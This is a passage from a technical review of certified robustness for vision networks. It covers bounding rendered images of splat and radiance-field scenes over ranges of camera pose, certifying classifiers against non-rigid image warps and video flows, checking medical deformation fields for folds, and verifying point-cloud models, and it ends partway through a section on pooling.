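Simulators and computer games usually build a scene from coloured triangles. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023) divided the camera positions in such a scene into regions where the camera takes exactly the same picture, so that one picture represents infinitely many positions. But detailed scenes have far too many regions to find them all. In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, the program found only 22 of the regions in its small starting area in more than nine hours.

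In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024) stored a range for each pixel's red, green and blue values instead of exact images. To decide which triangles can appear in a pixel, their method computes each triangle's nearest and farthest possible distance from the camera, then discards every triangle that another is certain to hide.

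Suppose a red triangle covers a pixel from every camera position, at a distance of 10 to 10.5, and a green triangle behind it is at least 20 away. The method then discards the green triangle, and the pixel is red. At a neighbouring pixel, the red triangle might be in view from only some of the positions. Nothing is then certain to hide the green triangle or the white background, so the pixel may be red, green or white. Storing these colours as a separate range for each channel gives 0 to 255 in all three channels, which also admits black and blue.

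Habeeb and colleagues used these interval images to check a simulated drone that follows a road by camera. In the scene of buildings, computing the interval image for the starting area took three minutes, and proving that the drone would fly 6.5 metres without a collision took 48 minutes. Analysing a 10.5-metre flight in a model of part of London, with 68,400 edges, took more than three days. The camera faces the same way throughout, so the guarantee covers changes in its position but not in its direction.

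### Scenes learned from photographs

In *Abstract Rendering* (March 2025), Li, Ji and colleagues extended the idea to cameras that turn and to scenes learned from photographs. Their system, AbstractSplat, works on Gaussian splats, which describe a scene as many coloured blobs that fade outwards from their centres. The test scenes contain between about 57,000 and 880,000 blobs. Later in 2025, Ji, Li and colleagues published a second paper with the same main title. Its system, AbstractRender, also handles radiance fields, and they used the bounds to certify neural networks.

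To draw a picture from splats, the renderer first converts the position and shape of every blob into the camera's coordinates. It then projects each blob onto the image plane, where it becomes a flat ellipse with a centre m and a 2-by-2 matrix S that describes its width and slant. The opacity of the ellipse at a pixel u is

a = o · exp(−½ (u − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (u − m)),

where o is the opacity at the centre. Finally, the renderer sorts the splats by depth and blends their colours c from front to back:

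C = a₁c₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂c₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃c₃ + …

The front splat contributes its colour in proportion to its opacity, and each splat behind it does the same with the light that the nearer ones let through. AbstractRender gives every splat one fixed colour, whereas in ordinary splat scenes the colour can vary with the viewing direction, which reproduces shiny surfaces better.

A radiance field stores the scene in a neural network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space. For each pixel, the renderer follows the line of sight from the camera, evaluates the network at evenly spaced points, converts each density into an opacity, and blends the colours with the same formula.

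Both kinds of scene soften the occlusion jumps that made Lipschitz bounds fail for sharp-edged objects. In a splat scene, the edge of a dark post consists of blobs that fade out over a short distance, so a pixel darkens steeply but without a jump as the post moves across it. Splats still cause one kind of jump, which occurs when two overlapping blobs swap places in the depth order.

### Inverting an uncertain matrix

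Most steps of the calculation are additions, multiplications and exponentials, for which the verification tool CROWN already has linear bounds. The matrix inverse S⁻¹ is harder to bound because the textbook formula divides by the determinant of S, and if the determinant can come close to zero, the result has an enormous range.

Ji and colleagues avoid most of this division with a Taylor series around a fixed reference matrix. The same idea works for ordinary numbers. To bound 1/x for x near 2, let e = (2 − x)/2. Then

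1/x = ½(1 + e + e² + e³ + …).

For x between 1.8 and 2.2, e is between -0.1 and 0.1, and all the terms after e³ add up to less than 0.00006. A certifier can therefore bound a short sum of powers, which needs only addition and multiplication, and widen the result by that remainder. For matrices, the series is valid as long as the deviation from the reference has a norm below 1. Otherwise, the certifier has to divide the range of poses further. In an example with an uncertain 2-by-2 matrix, the textbook formula gives bounds of width 1.22 and the series gives bounds of width 0.70. Random sampling finds a spread of 0.66.

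Long, thin splats are still hard to bound because their determinants are nearly zero. Li, Ji and colleagues describe one whose matrix entries vary by at most 1.2%, yet after inversion one entry ranges from 37.9 to 51.9. They retrained the scene with a penalty on thin splats, which visibly tightened the bounds. However, those bounds apply to a scene chosen partly because it was easy to bound.

### Which splat is in front?

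The blending formula takes the splats in order of depth, and that order may depend on the camera pose. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two white splats of opacity 0.8 and 0.5, at depths x and x + 1, where x can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The splat of opacity 0.8 is always in front, so the true brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Interval arithmetic puts one splat at a depth between −1 and 1 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't determine which splat is in front, and the front and back opacities each get the range 0.5 to 0.8. The share of light that passes the front splat then ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. The lowest brightness is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the highest is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is brighter than white. The upper bound uses the 0.8 splat twice, once in front and once behind. It also lets half the light through a front splat that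 blocks 80% of it.

Both systems therefore replace sorting with pairwise comparisons. Let I(z) be 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let dᵢ be the depth of splat i. The contribution of splat i to the pixel is

cᵢ · aᵢ · Π (1 − aⱼ · I(dᵢ − dⱼ)),

where the product runs over all splats j. A splat that is further away than i contributes a factor of 1 and has no effect. The formula gives the same colour as sorting, but the order now enters only through differences in depth. In the example, the difference is x − (x + 1) = −1 whatever x is, so linear bounds recognise that the order is fixed, and the brightness comes out as exactly 0.9.

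Shifting a camera without turning it changes every depth by the same amount, as in this example, so only turning the camera can change the order. If the two white splats could swap places, and the certifier could bound each comparison only between 0 and 1, the pairwise formula would give bounds of 0.5 to 1.3. These are wider than the bounds from sorting, although the brightness is 0.9 in either order. The certifier could split the range of poses where the two depths are equal, so that each part has a fixed order. But a scene with 50,000 splats has more than a billion pairs, and no certifier could make a separate split for each.

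Pairwise comparison still worked well in a small test. Li, Ji and colleagues placed a red, a green and a blue splat in front of a camera whose position was uncertain. At one pixel, the upper bound for red was 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparisons, and the highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

Computing time grows with the square of the number of splats. AbstractSplat divides the image into small tiles and processes each tile's splats in batches on a graphics processor. For one 48-by-48-pixel image, larger tiles and batches cut the time from 283 to 91 seconds but raised memory use from about 2 to 21 gigabytes.

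### Blending from back to front

Even if the order is known, the blending formula causes slack because the front opacity a₁ appears in every term. If a certifier bounds the terms separately, a₁ can be high in one term and low in the next. Ji and colleagues therefore start with black behind the last sample and work forwards. For each sample i, they replace the colour C found so far with

aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)C.

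The nested calculation uses each opacity in only one step. Each step takes a weighted average of one sample's colour and the colour of everything behind it, so the result can't be brighter than the brightest colour in the scene. In an example with five samples, where each opacity can vary by 0.1 in either direction, bounding the terms separately gives a brightness between 0.780 and 1.029, while the nested calculation gives 0.826 to 0.926. In 10,000 random trials, the brightness stayed between 0.831 and 0.922.

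The nested calculation requires a fixed order. Radiance fields always have one because their sample points lie one behind another along the line of sight. The order of splats stays fixed only while the camera doesn't turn, so AbstractRender's bounds are usually looser for splats than for radiance fields.

### How wide are the bounds?

To measure the precision of an abstract image, Ji and colleagues treated the red, green and blue values as three coordinates and computed the distance between each pixel's lower and upper bounds. The average over all pixels is 0 if the image is known exactly and √3 (about 1.73) if every pixel could have any colour. For comparison, they divided each range of camera movement into cells, rendered 50 random views per cell, and measured the spread of the pixel values. This sampling can only underestimate the true spread, because random views can miss the extremes.

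| Scene | Camera movement | Splats | Radiance field | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yaw, range of 0.1 radians (5.7°) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Garden | Shift, 0.5 m | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Lego bulldozer | Yaw, range of 0.1 radians (5.7°) | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Airport | Roll, range of 0.03 radians (1.7°) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Airplane | Shift, 2 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Pine trees | Shift, 2 m | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

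The abstract of Ji and colleagues' paper reports "up to 3% over-approximation error" relative to sampling, but the test results don't support 3% as an upper limit. The bounds for the chair's radiance field match the sampled spread to two decimal places, but the garden's are 9% wider. Across the nine camera-movement tests, the splat bounds are between 1.15 and 4.5 times as wide as the sampled spread, and the radiance field bounds are up to 3.8 times as wide. The paper doesn't define the percentage, which may describe only the best cases.

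The comparison for radiance fields is also rough. The sampled figures for the bulldozer and the pine trees are the same as in the March paper, which dealt only with splats, so they seem to come from a splat version of each scene. Each radiance field is learned separately and has its own errors.

These averages hide much of the slack in individual cells. They cover a whole range of movement. The system bounds each cell in that range and then merges the results, so much of the width is real change in the picture. In several tests in the March paper where the range was not divided, the bounds were roughly 9 to 20 times as wide as the sampled spread. For a 5-centimetre shift in the garden, the width averaged 1.10 for the bounds and 0.08 for the samples. A network verifier receives the bounds for one cell at a time, so the cells must be narrow enough that this slack does not matter.

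Li, Ji and colleagues also compared AbstractSplat with the interval images of Habeeb and colleagues, after converting the triangle scenes into splats. AbstractSplat was 2 to 14 times as fast in most tests. In one view of the pine trees, its average bound width was 0.07 for movements of up to 1 centimetre, close to the interval image's 0.05. For movements of up to 2 centimetres, its width rose to 0.24, while the interval image's stayed at 0.05. Splats make it possible to bound camera turns and photographed scenes, but the older method gives tighter bounds over wide cells when the camera only shifts in a triangle scene.

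### A full circle around an airplane

Ji and colleagues tested whether abstract images are tight enough to certify a classifier. A virtual camera circled an object at a fixed distance and height, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 classified the object. They divided the circle into 62,832 cells of 0.0057° each for the splat scenes and 3,142 cells of 0.11° each for the radiance fields. They then computed an abstract image for every cell and passed it to CROWN.

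| Object | Scene type | Cells that passed sampling | Certified cells | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 1,140.5 |
| Car | Splats | 96.3% | 76.7% | 879.6 |
| Truck | Splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 963.4 |
| Airplane | Radiance field | 25.6% | 22.8% | 94.3 |
| Car | Radiance field | 75.9% | 42.1% | 118.6 |

The percentages are shares of the circle around a single object, so they cannot be compared with certified accuracy over a set of test images. For the airplane in the splat scene, the certified cells add up to about 268° of the circle, and the network gives the right label at every angle within them. It mislabelled at least one sampled view in 4% of cells, and the remaining 21.5% are undecided.

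Loose bounds probably explain most of the undecided cells. Moving the camera 0.0057° along the circle shifts the details of a 32-pixel picture by at most a few thousandths of a pixel. The picture barely changes within a cell, so sampling would catch almost every failure. The true share of safe cells for this airplane is therefore probably close to 96%. Most of the 40% of cells that are undecided for the truck are probably safe for the same reason.

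The figure for the airplane in the radiance field is low for a different reason, which is that the network gave wrong labels over most of the circle. The camera was 40 metres from the airplane and 36 metres above it, so it looked down steeply. AbstractRender certified nearly nine tenths of the cells that passed sampling, even though they were 20 times as wide as the cells in the splat scenes.

Most certified views show more of the object or its distinctive features, such as the side of the airplane or car. A driver or pilot can't choose the most convenient angle, so the uncertified angles matter as much as the total share of the circle that is certified.

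Ji and colleagues used the same method for two other tasks in which the camera shifts along a line. One network estimates the camera's pose relative to an object, and a cell counts as certified if the position error stays within 20% throughout. The other, based on YOLO2, detects objects. The ranges of movement were between 1 and 20 metres.

| Object and scene type | Pose, passed sampling | Pose, certified | Detection, passed sampling | Detection, certified |
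|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 52.4% | 23.3% | 81.5% | 51.4% |
| Truck, splats | 37.6% | 22.2% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| Airplane, radiance field | 46.7% | 37.2% | 92.2% | 80.4% |
| Truck, radiance field | 75.1% | 70.0% | 100.0% | 71.0% |

In a quarter to almost two thirds of the cells, the pose estimator failed on at least one sample, so its main problem is accuracy, and tighter bounds would only partly help. The detection certificates guarantee that the detector returns a box with confidence above a threshold, but not that the box is in the right place. The threshold was about 0.45 for the splat scenes and 0.12 for the radiance fields, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

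AbstractRender passes the network a separate range for each pixel, which discards the relations between pixels, as the box does for flat images. Ji and colleagues list this as a limitation. Giving the network bounds that are linear in the camera's angle would keep some of these relations and might settle many undecided cells.

### The cost of a second axis

Each of these network tests varies a single number, either an angle or a distance. The test on the circle around the airplane took 19 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 1.1 seconds per cell. If the camera could also move through a second full circle at the same resolution, each of the 62,832 cells would be divided into 62,832, and the calculation would take about 136 years at the same rate. The 136-year figure is this report's own estimate (1,140.5 minutes multiplied by 62,832), not one from Ji and colleagues.

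Most uses don't require a full second circle. The braking car in the introduction tilts its camera by at most 3° either way. That range divides into 1,047 cells of the same width, which would take 19 minutes. Adding yaw over the same range would raise the time to two weeks, and adding roll as well would raise it to 40 years, still without covering the three shifts.

Each cell is a separate task, so a thousand graphics processors could finish the 136-year calculation in about 50 days, but a third full axis would multiply the work by another 62,832. The estimate is also optimistic, because it keeps the cells the same width when two parameters vary together. Each added parameter widens every pixel's range, so the cells may need to be narrower.

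Cells of different sizes would save more. The AbstractRender tests use equal cells around the circle, although the network is probably far more confident about some views than others. A certifier could start with wide cells and divide only those it fails to certify, as branch and bound does. For the airplane, halving only the roughly 13,500 undecided cells would add about eight hours. Nobody has reported such a test with AbstractRender, so the saving with six parameters is unknown.

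*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) covers all six pose parameters at once, but for much simpler pictures. It bounds the black-and-white image of a known flat shape, such as runway markings. The method computes where each corner of the shape can appear for a range of poses and encloses all these positions in a polygon. Any pixel outside the polygon is certain to stay dark. The calculation needs no neural network or depth order.

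Their simulated landing covers a space of 100 by 200 by 300 metres, in which one angle can vary by 90° and the other two by 10° each. They divided this space into between 1,405 and 5,979 cells, depending on the shape, or about four divisions along each parameter. Preparing the bounds took between ten minutes and two hours on a laptop processor.

So few cells are enough because Ladner and colleagues solve an easier problem, finding which poses could have produced a given picture. A cell with loose bounds merely stays on the list of candidates, whereas in a classifier test it leaves the label unproved. In tests on 100 simulated pictures, the returned set always contained the true pose and filled less than 1% of the pose space on average. Ladner and colleagues suggest that abstract rendering could use their bounds, but a certificate for a classifier in a photographed scene would also have to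 account for colours, shading and hidden surfaces.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the renderer with a neural network that generates the camera image directly from the state of the system, such as the angle of a pendulum. The method then finds the lowest and highest value of every pixel by solving two linear optimisation problems. A small network is easier to bound than thousands of overlapping splats, but the result depends on how accurately the network imitates the camera.

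### Changing the scene instead of the camera

The same calculation can also cover a range of scenes, because the position, colour and opacity of a splat are inputs to the renderer, like the camera pose. Li, Ji and colleagues tried this on two trees beside a road, with the camera fixed. In separate tests, they let the red value of the trees' splats rise by up to 0.5, moved the splats by up to one metre, and made them partly transparent. The pixel bounds contained all the sampled images in each test, though they were somewhat loose for the change in transparency.

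Ji and colleagues measured the width of such bounds and added changes of hue and saturation across whole radiance fields. For hue, the average width for a drum kit was 0.63, close to the sampled spread of 0.62, but for a chair it was 0.65, against a sampled spread of 0.37. The bounds were about two and a half times as wide as the sampled spread when the trees' splats moved by up to 0.1, and about twice as wide for changes in opacity.

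Neither paper passes its pixel bounds for a varying scene to a neural network, so neither shows that any classifier's label stays the same when a tree moves or changes colour. The papers also don't specify whether all the splats of a tree move together or each may move separately. If they move together, a single number describes the change and the tree keeps its shape. If each moves separately, the bounds must also cover trees whose splats have scattered, which would make them much harder to use in a proof.

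All these guarantees apply only to the stored scene. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls it an open question whether splats and radiance fields are sound substitutes for real scenes. In *QuantileGS*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this question statistically by estimating how far a rendered pixel's colour may differ from the colour in a real photograph.

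## What can be guaranteed when an image is warped non-rigidly?

A non-rigid warp moves different parts of a picture by different amounts, like the reflection of a sign in rippling water. Given a deformation field τ, pixel (i, j) of the warped picture takes its value from the point (i, j) + τ(i, j) in the original, using the same interpolation as for a rotation. The field has two numbers per pixel, or 1,568 for a 28-by-28-pixel digit.

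Ruoss and colleagues put two limits on the displacement field. The displacement limit δ caps how far any pixel may move horizontally or vertically. The smoothness limit γ caps how much the displacements of two adjacent pixels may differ in either direction. A shift of the whole image satisfies γ = 0 because every pixel moves by the same amount.

Ruoss and colleagues advise against using their method for rotations, which they say need large values of both limits. Judging by the rotation formula, only δ seems to be a serious obstacle. Ignoring the border, a 2° rotation of a digit needs δ = 0.48 and γ = 0.035, both within the range they tested. A 10° rotation needs γ = 0.17, which is still modest, but it moves the corners by 2.5 pixels.

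### Two pixels that can't move apart

The method first computes the range of values each pixel can take. Between four neighbouring pixels, the interpolated value is A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, where (v, w) is the reading position. This is linear in each coordinate when the other is fixed, so its smallest and largest values over a rectangle aligned with the pixel grid occur at corners. For movements of less than one pixel, the reading position stays within a small square, which the pixel grid cuts into four such rectangles. These have nine distinct corners, so the certifier gets the exact range by evaluating those nine points.

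These ranges let each pixel vary independently. To include the smoothness limit, Ruoss and colleagues also enclose each pixel's value between two planes, which are linear in that pixel's displacement. They illustrate the gain with a network that has two input pixels, x₀ and x₁, and gives the right label if x₁ − x₀ stays above 0.125. Each pixel may move by up to 0.5, and their displacements may differ by up to 0.25. The exact ranges are 0 to 0.25 for x₀ and 0.25 to 0.75 for x₁. With these ranges alone, x₁ − x₀ could be as low as 0, so the proof fails.

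Let v and w now be the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. The planes give x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w, and therefore

x₁ − x₀ ≥ 0.375 + 0.5w − 0.25v.

If v and w can vary independently, the lowest value is still 0, at w = −0.5 and v = 0.5. The smoothness limit rules this out, because the two pixels would have to move half a pixel each in opposite directions. With w = −0.5, v can be at most −0.25, and the difference is at least 0.1875, which is enough for the proof.

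DeepG's lines for rotation don't need this extra step, because all pixels share one angle. In a free warp, the planes alone add nothing, because each pixel has its own displacement. For a real network, a linear program finds the lowest value that the planes and smoothness limits allow across all pixels together.

### How many images this certifies

The table gives the percentage of 100 images certified for one small network per dataset. The exact solver, the slower of the two verifiers, had a time limit of five minutes per image.

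| Images | Largest movement | Verifier | No smoothness limit | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 pixels | Bound propagation | 51% | 78% | 91% | 92% |
| MNIST | 0.3 pixels | Exact solver | 97% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| MNIST | 0.5 pixels | Bound propagation | 0% | 7% | 32% | 35% |
| MNIST | 0.5 pixels | Exact solver | 76% | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 pixels | Bound propagation | 40% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
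| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 pixels | Exact solver | 47% | 56% | 70% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 pixels | Bound propagation | 20% | 23% | 27% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 pixels | Exact solver | 32% | 47% | 53% | 53% |

We can learn little about elastic warps from the last column, because with γ = 0.001 the displacements at the two ends of a 28-pixel row can differ by at most 0.027 of a pixel, so the warp is almost a plain shift. With γ = 0.1, the displacement can change from −0.5 to 0.5 within ten pixels, which is in principle a visible ripple, though half a pixel is still a very small movement. The γ = 0.1 column is therefore the best measure of how well the method can handle real bending.

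The CIFAR-10 figures can't be certified accuracies, because the network labels only 42.6% of test images correctly. They are either percentages of the correctly labelled images, or they also count images whose wrong label no warp changes. In the first case, the 71% corresponds to a certified accuracy of about 30%.

Larger movements quickly become too hard to certify. On another small MNIST network, with no smoothness limit, the exact solver certified 50% of images for movements of up to 0.5 pixels but only 5% for movements of up to 0.9. The solver can also work on larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 108,000 neurons, it certified 89% of images for movements of 0.4 pixels with γ = 0.1, taking about 19 minutes per image. But that network was trained to be provably robust, and it labels only 27.7% of test images correctly.

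The box is also somewhat loose because it lets a pixel's red, green and blue values vary separately, although all three depend on the same displacement. Ruoss and colleagues sampled 10,000 warps of up to one pixel and found that the sampled ranges filled almost 99% of the box. This confirms that each range is tight, but it can't detect combinations of the three colours that no displacement would produce.

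### A vote over thousands of small warps

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi et al., 2021) applies randomized smoothing to the displacement field. The classifier adds independent Gaussian noise to every displacement, warps the image, and takes a vote over many warps. The usual formula then gives a radius R such that the label stays the same for every field whose ℓ2 norm is at most R.

At a radius of 2 pixels, the reported certified accuracy is about 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. In the detailed results, CIFAR-10 reaches 69% at the best noise level, where the position each pixel is read from has a standard deviation of 1.6 pixels in each direction. Certifying each image takes about nine seconds, and the networks are ordinary ResNets that an exact solver could not handle.

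A radius of 2 is much smaller than it looks. If every pixel of a 32-by-32 image moves by 2 pixels, the norm of the field is

√(32 · 32 · 2²) = 2 · 32 = 64.

Alfarra and colleagues discuss the same example but give √(2MN) for an image of M by N pixels, which would be about 45, while their definition gives 64. By either figure, a two-pixel shift is far outside the certified set. A radius of 2 allows one pixel to move by 2, an 8-by-8 patch by a quarter of a pixel, or the whole picture by one sixteenth of a pixel. On a 224-by-224 image, the same radius would cover a shift of the whole picture by less than one hundredth of a pixel.

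More noise increases the radius only up to a point. With the strongest noise Alfarra and colleagues tested, each pixel takes its colour from a point displaced at random, with a standard deviation of 14 pixels, almost half the width of the picture. The CIFAR-10 network still reached 42% certified accuracy at radius 10, while the MNIST network fell to about the level of guessing. A network that can classify such scrambled photographs is probably relying on their colours, and they also suggest that colour explains some of the large radii.

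Even a better proof could not certify a radius of 64 for handwritten digits. Suppose again that a 3 becomes an 8 when 20 black pixels turn white, and that each of these pixels can copy its white from a stroke three pixels away. The vector field for this warp has a norm of √(20 · 3²), or about 13, so a classifier that labels both digits correctly must change its answer within that distance.

The displacement limit of Ruoss and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it applies to each pixel separately. A limit of half a pixel horizontally and vertically allows displacements with a total norm of almost 20 on an MNIST digit, which the ball of radius 2 excludes. But the limit doesn't allow a single pixel to move by 2 pixels, which the ball allows, so neither set contains the other.

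### Fewer numbers, larger movements

Alfarra and colleagues certify against much larger movements by adding noise to the few parameters that generate the whole displacement field. A shift needs two parameters, and any combination of rotation, scaling, shear and shift needs six. For bending, they build the field from the lowest frequencies of a discrete cosine transform. The horizontal displacements are a sum of four patterns: a constant, half a wave across the picture, half a wave down it, and the product of those two half waves. The vertical displacements use the same four patterns with their own coefficients, which makes eight parameters in all.

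| Family of warps on CIFAR-10 | Numbers with noise | Certified range | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | Up to 10 pixels in any direction | 78% |
| Rotation, scaling and shift together | 6 | 10°, 20% and 5 pixels | 50% |
| Slow waves | 8 | Coefficients with a norm of up to 0.2 | 69% |
| Any deformation field | 2,048 | Fields with a norm of up to 2 | 69% |

The ten-pixel shift in the first row is a field of norm 320. The noise moves all pixels together, so the picture stays recognisable and the network can learn to classify the noisy copies consistently. But the certificate does not cover any warp outside the family, even one that differs from a shift only by a faint ripple.

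The slow waves are the most interesting family for objects that bend, but their certified range is hard to picture. Alfarra and colleagues illustrate it with sample images in which digits change their handwriting style and photographs appear to ripple. Nobody has shown that eight waves are enough to describe how cloth, skin or sheet metal moves. Finer waves would describe it better, but k patterns in each direction need 2k² parameters, so 16 by 16 waves would need 512.

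### A picture that arrives already warped

The guarantee in *DeformRS* is also weaker than it first appears, because the theorem assumes that the smoothed classifier receives both the original picture and the field. The classifier adds noise to the field and then warps the original once. A camera looking through rippling water captures only the warped picture, so the classifier has to warp it a second time to make a prediction.

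As with rotations, the second interpolation changes the vote. With free warps, the second warp also changes which displacement applies. Suppose the noise makes a pixel take its colour from three pixels to its right in the received image. That colour came from the displacement there, but the theorem uses the displacement at the original pixel. The two displacements are close for smooth fields, but a certificate would have to bound the difference, as Fischer and colleagues do for rotations.

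Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate is relaxed, and recommend it for simulators and generative models, where an attacker controls the deformation's parameters. Their result of about 37% for ImageNet rotations within 30° therefore does not replace the 30.4% that Li and colleagues certified for images that had actually been rotated.

### A bound that ignores the number of pixels

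Wavelet scattering, a way to compute image features with fixed filters instead of learned ones, has a guarantee that depends on smoothness alone. *Riesz feature representation* (2023) states the result, which the mathematician Stéphane Mallat proved. If Φ(f) is the list of features of an image f, then warping f changes the features by at most

C · ‖f‖ · ‖∇τ‖∞,

where ‖∇τ‖∞ is the steepest change in the displacement from one place to the next and C is a constant. A plain shift has no such change, so the bound is zero however far the picture moves. The number of pixels doesn't appear either, which avoids the dimension problem.

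Turning this into a certificate would require a value for C, and the theorem shows only that some C exists. It would also require a classifier whose scores change by at most a known multiple of the change in the features. If C is large, the certified warps could again be invisible. The theorem also requires smooth fields, and *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026) states it for gradients below one half.

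### Warps between video frames

Moving objects and cameras in a video produce a deformation field from each frame to the next, called optical flow. In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) measure the smallest change an attacker has to make to these flows before a network misclassifies the action, which they call the maximum safe radius.

The method divides the possible flows into a grid with step τ. It then searches the grid as a cooperative game in which one player picks a flow and the other moves some of its values up or down by one step. The search always expands the branch with the lowest estimated distance, so it produces a lower bound that rises over time. Separately, a gradient-based attack looks for changes that fool the network, and each one it finds gives an upper bound.

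For a clip of a hammer throw, the lower bound reached 52.95 after 1,000 rounds, and the upper bound was 5,670.31 after 20 steps of the attack. The true radius could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100. If the distances are in pixels, a radius of 52.95 would allow every pixel in a single 224-by-224 flow to move by about 0.24 pixels. Each round of the search took minutes at first and up to hours later.

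The guarantee between grid points depends on a Lipschitz constant for the network. Wu and Kwiatkowska define this constant for changes to the video but measure the radius in changes to the flow. They say that the relation between the two depends on the program that extracts the flow, and they leave it open. They also say that the method covers every input within the lower bound, while Ruoss and colleagues say it covers only a finite set of grid points. Without that relation, Ruoss and colleagues' narrower description is safer. The results also apply only to individual clips and do not give a certified accuracy over a test set.

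Little has followed this work. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, name it as the only earlier formal verification of video classifiers. Their tool verified 7 of 10 four-frame clips of moving digits, but only against pixel noise of up to 3 of 255 brightness levels.

### Elastic warps in medical images

Certifying smooth warps would be useful in medical imaging because organs differ in shape between patients. *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (2025) describes how developers add elastic deformations to training images to imitate this variety. But the medical certification work that *CalCErt* (2026) reviews still focuses on noise and other bounded perturbations, using randomized smoothing to protect networks against them. Tumlin and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee for networks that outline lungs in X-rays, but it covers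 most inputs drawn from a distribution, so it doesn't rule out a rare harmful warp.

One recent certificate covers the warp itself. Doctors and researchers align brain scans by computing a deformation field from one scan to another, and the result is usable only if the field never folds over itself. *Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (Zhao, Zhou and Liao, 2026) proves that a field has no folds using the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which a warp changes volume at each point. The determinant is negative where the warp mirrors the image.

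The usual check estimates this factor, the determinant, only at grid points and can miss folds between them. In a flat example by Zhao and colleagues, one grid point moves by 1.5 grid spacings and passes its neighbour. The check misses this fold because it compares the points on either side of each grid point and skips the point itself. Their test bounds the determinant over every whole grid cell. When they applied it to maps from ANTs SyN, an established alignment method, it found bad cells in every map, typically about ten, and the usual check had missed them all.

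Such a test could help a certifier decide which warps belong in the set, but it doesn't show how a classifier will respond to them. For flat images, the smoothness limit can already rule out folds. With bilinear interpolation, the determinant is at least (1 − γ)² − γ² = 1 − 2γ, so the image can't fold anywhere if γ is below one half. At γ = 0.1, no part of the picture shrinks to less than 80% of its area.

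### Folds, hidden parts and new surfaces

A fold in a deformation field repeats part of the photograph, partly in mirror image, whereas a fold in a physical object hides part of the object's surface, such as some of the lettering on a stop sign.

A warp can reproduce a fold only by skipping the strip that the fold hides. If the strip is 10 pixels wide, the warp must sample the neighbouring pixels on either side of the crease from points 11 pixels apart. Their displacements then differ by 10 pixels, which is 100 times the limit of γ = 0.1. Raising γ enough to allow this would also admit warps that tear the image apart anywhere else.

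A warp also cannot reveal the bare metal on the back of the folded plate or darken the part of the sign that has turned away from the light.

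## What can be guaranteed when a 3D shape itself bends or twists?

Certificates for changes of shape are most advanced for networks that classify point clouds directly, without an image. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, and a complete one includes the back of a folded sign as well as the front, unlike a photograph. Certification is further along for these networks because a formula gives the new position of every point, so the certifier doesn't need a renderer. It also doesn't need to interpolate, because a point can move to any position, whereas colours in an image must be assigned to a pixel grid.

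Programs usually centre a cloud and scale it to fit inside a ball of radius 1. A twist about the vertical axis then moves the point (x, y, z) to

(x cos θz − y sin θz, x sin θz + y cos θz, z).

Each horizontal slice of the object turns rigidly by an angle θz, where z is its height. For θ = 20°, the point (0.6, 0, 0.5) turns by 10° and lands at (0.591, 0.104, 0.5), while a point at height −0.5 turns by 10° the other way. An object as tall as the ball spans heights from −1 to 1, so its top and bottom turn by 40° relative to each other.

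A taper moves the point (x, y, z) to (x(1 + θz), y(1 + θz), z), which widens one end of the object and narrows the other. With θ = 0.2, the slice at z = 0.5 becomes 10% wider and the slice at z = −0.5 becomes 10% narrower.

### Tangents and a better bound for pooling

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier for such models. 3DCertify replaces each point's curved path with a tangent at the middle of the parameter range, plus a margin for error. To set the margin, it uses interval arithmetic to bound the path's second derivative over the whole range, which limits how far the path can curve away from the tangent.

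For the point (0.6, 0, 0.5) and twists within 20° (0.349 radians), the tangent at θ = 0 gives x = 0.6 and y = 0.3θ. The margins guarantee that x stays between 0.591 and 0.6 and y stays within 0.002 of 0.3θ. For a shear, which moves every point in a straight line, the margin is zero.

Lorenz and colleagues also extended DeepG, the line-fitting method for rotated images, to point clouds. In most tests, DeepG certified the same share of objects as the tangents but took far longer. For a combined twist, taper and rotation, computing the bounds took 65 seconds with DeepG and 65 milliseconds with tangents.

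These bounds are tight, and most of the slack comes from inside the network. Lorenz and colleagues tested PointNet, which uses the same small network to compute 1,024 features for each point separately. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points, and a few more layers turn these maxima into class scores. Pooling makes the output independent of the order of the points, but it is hard to bound over hundreds of points.

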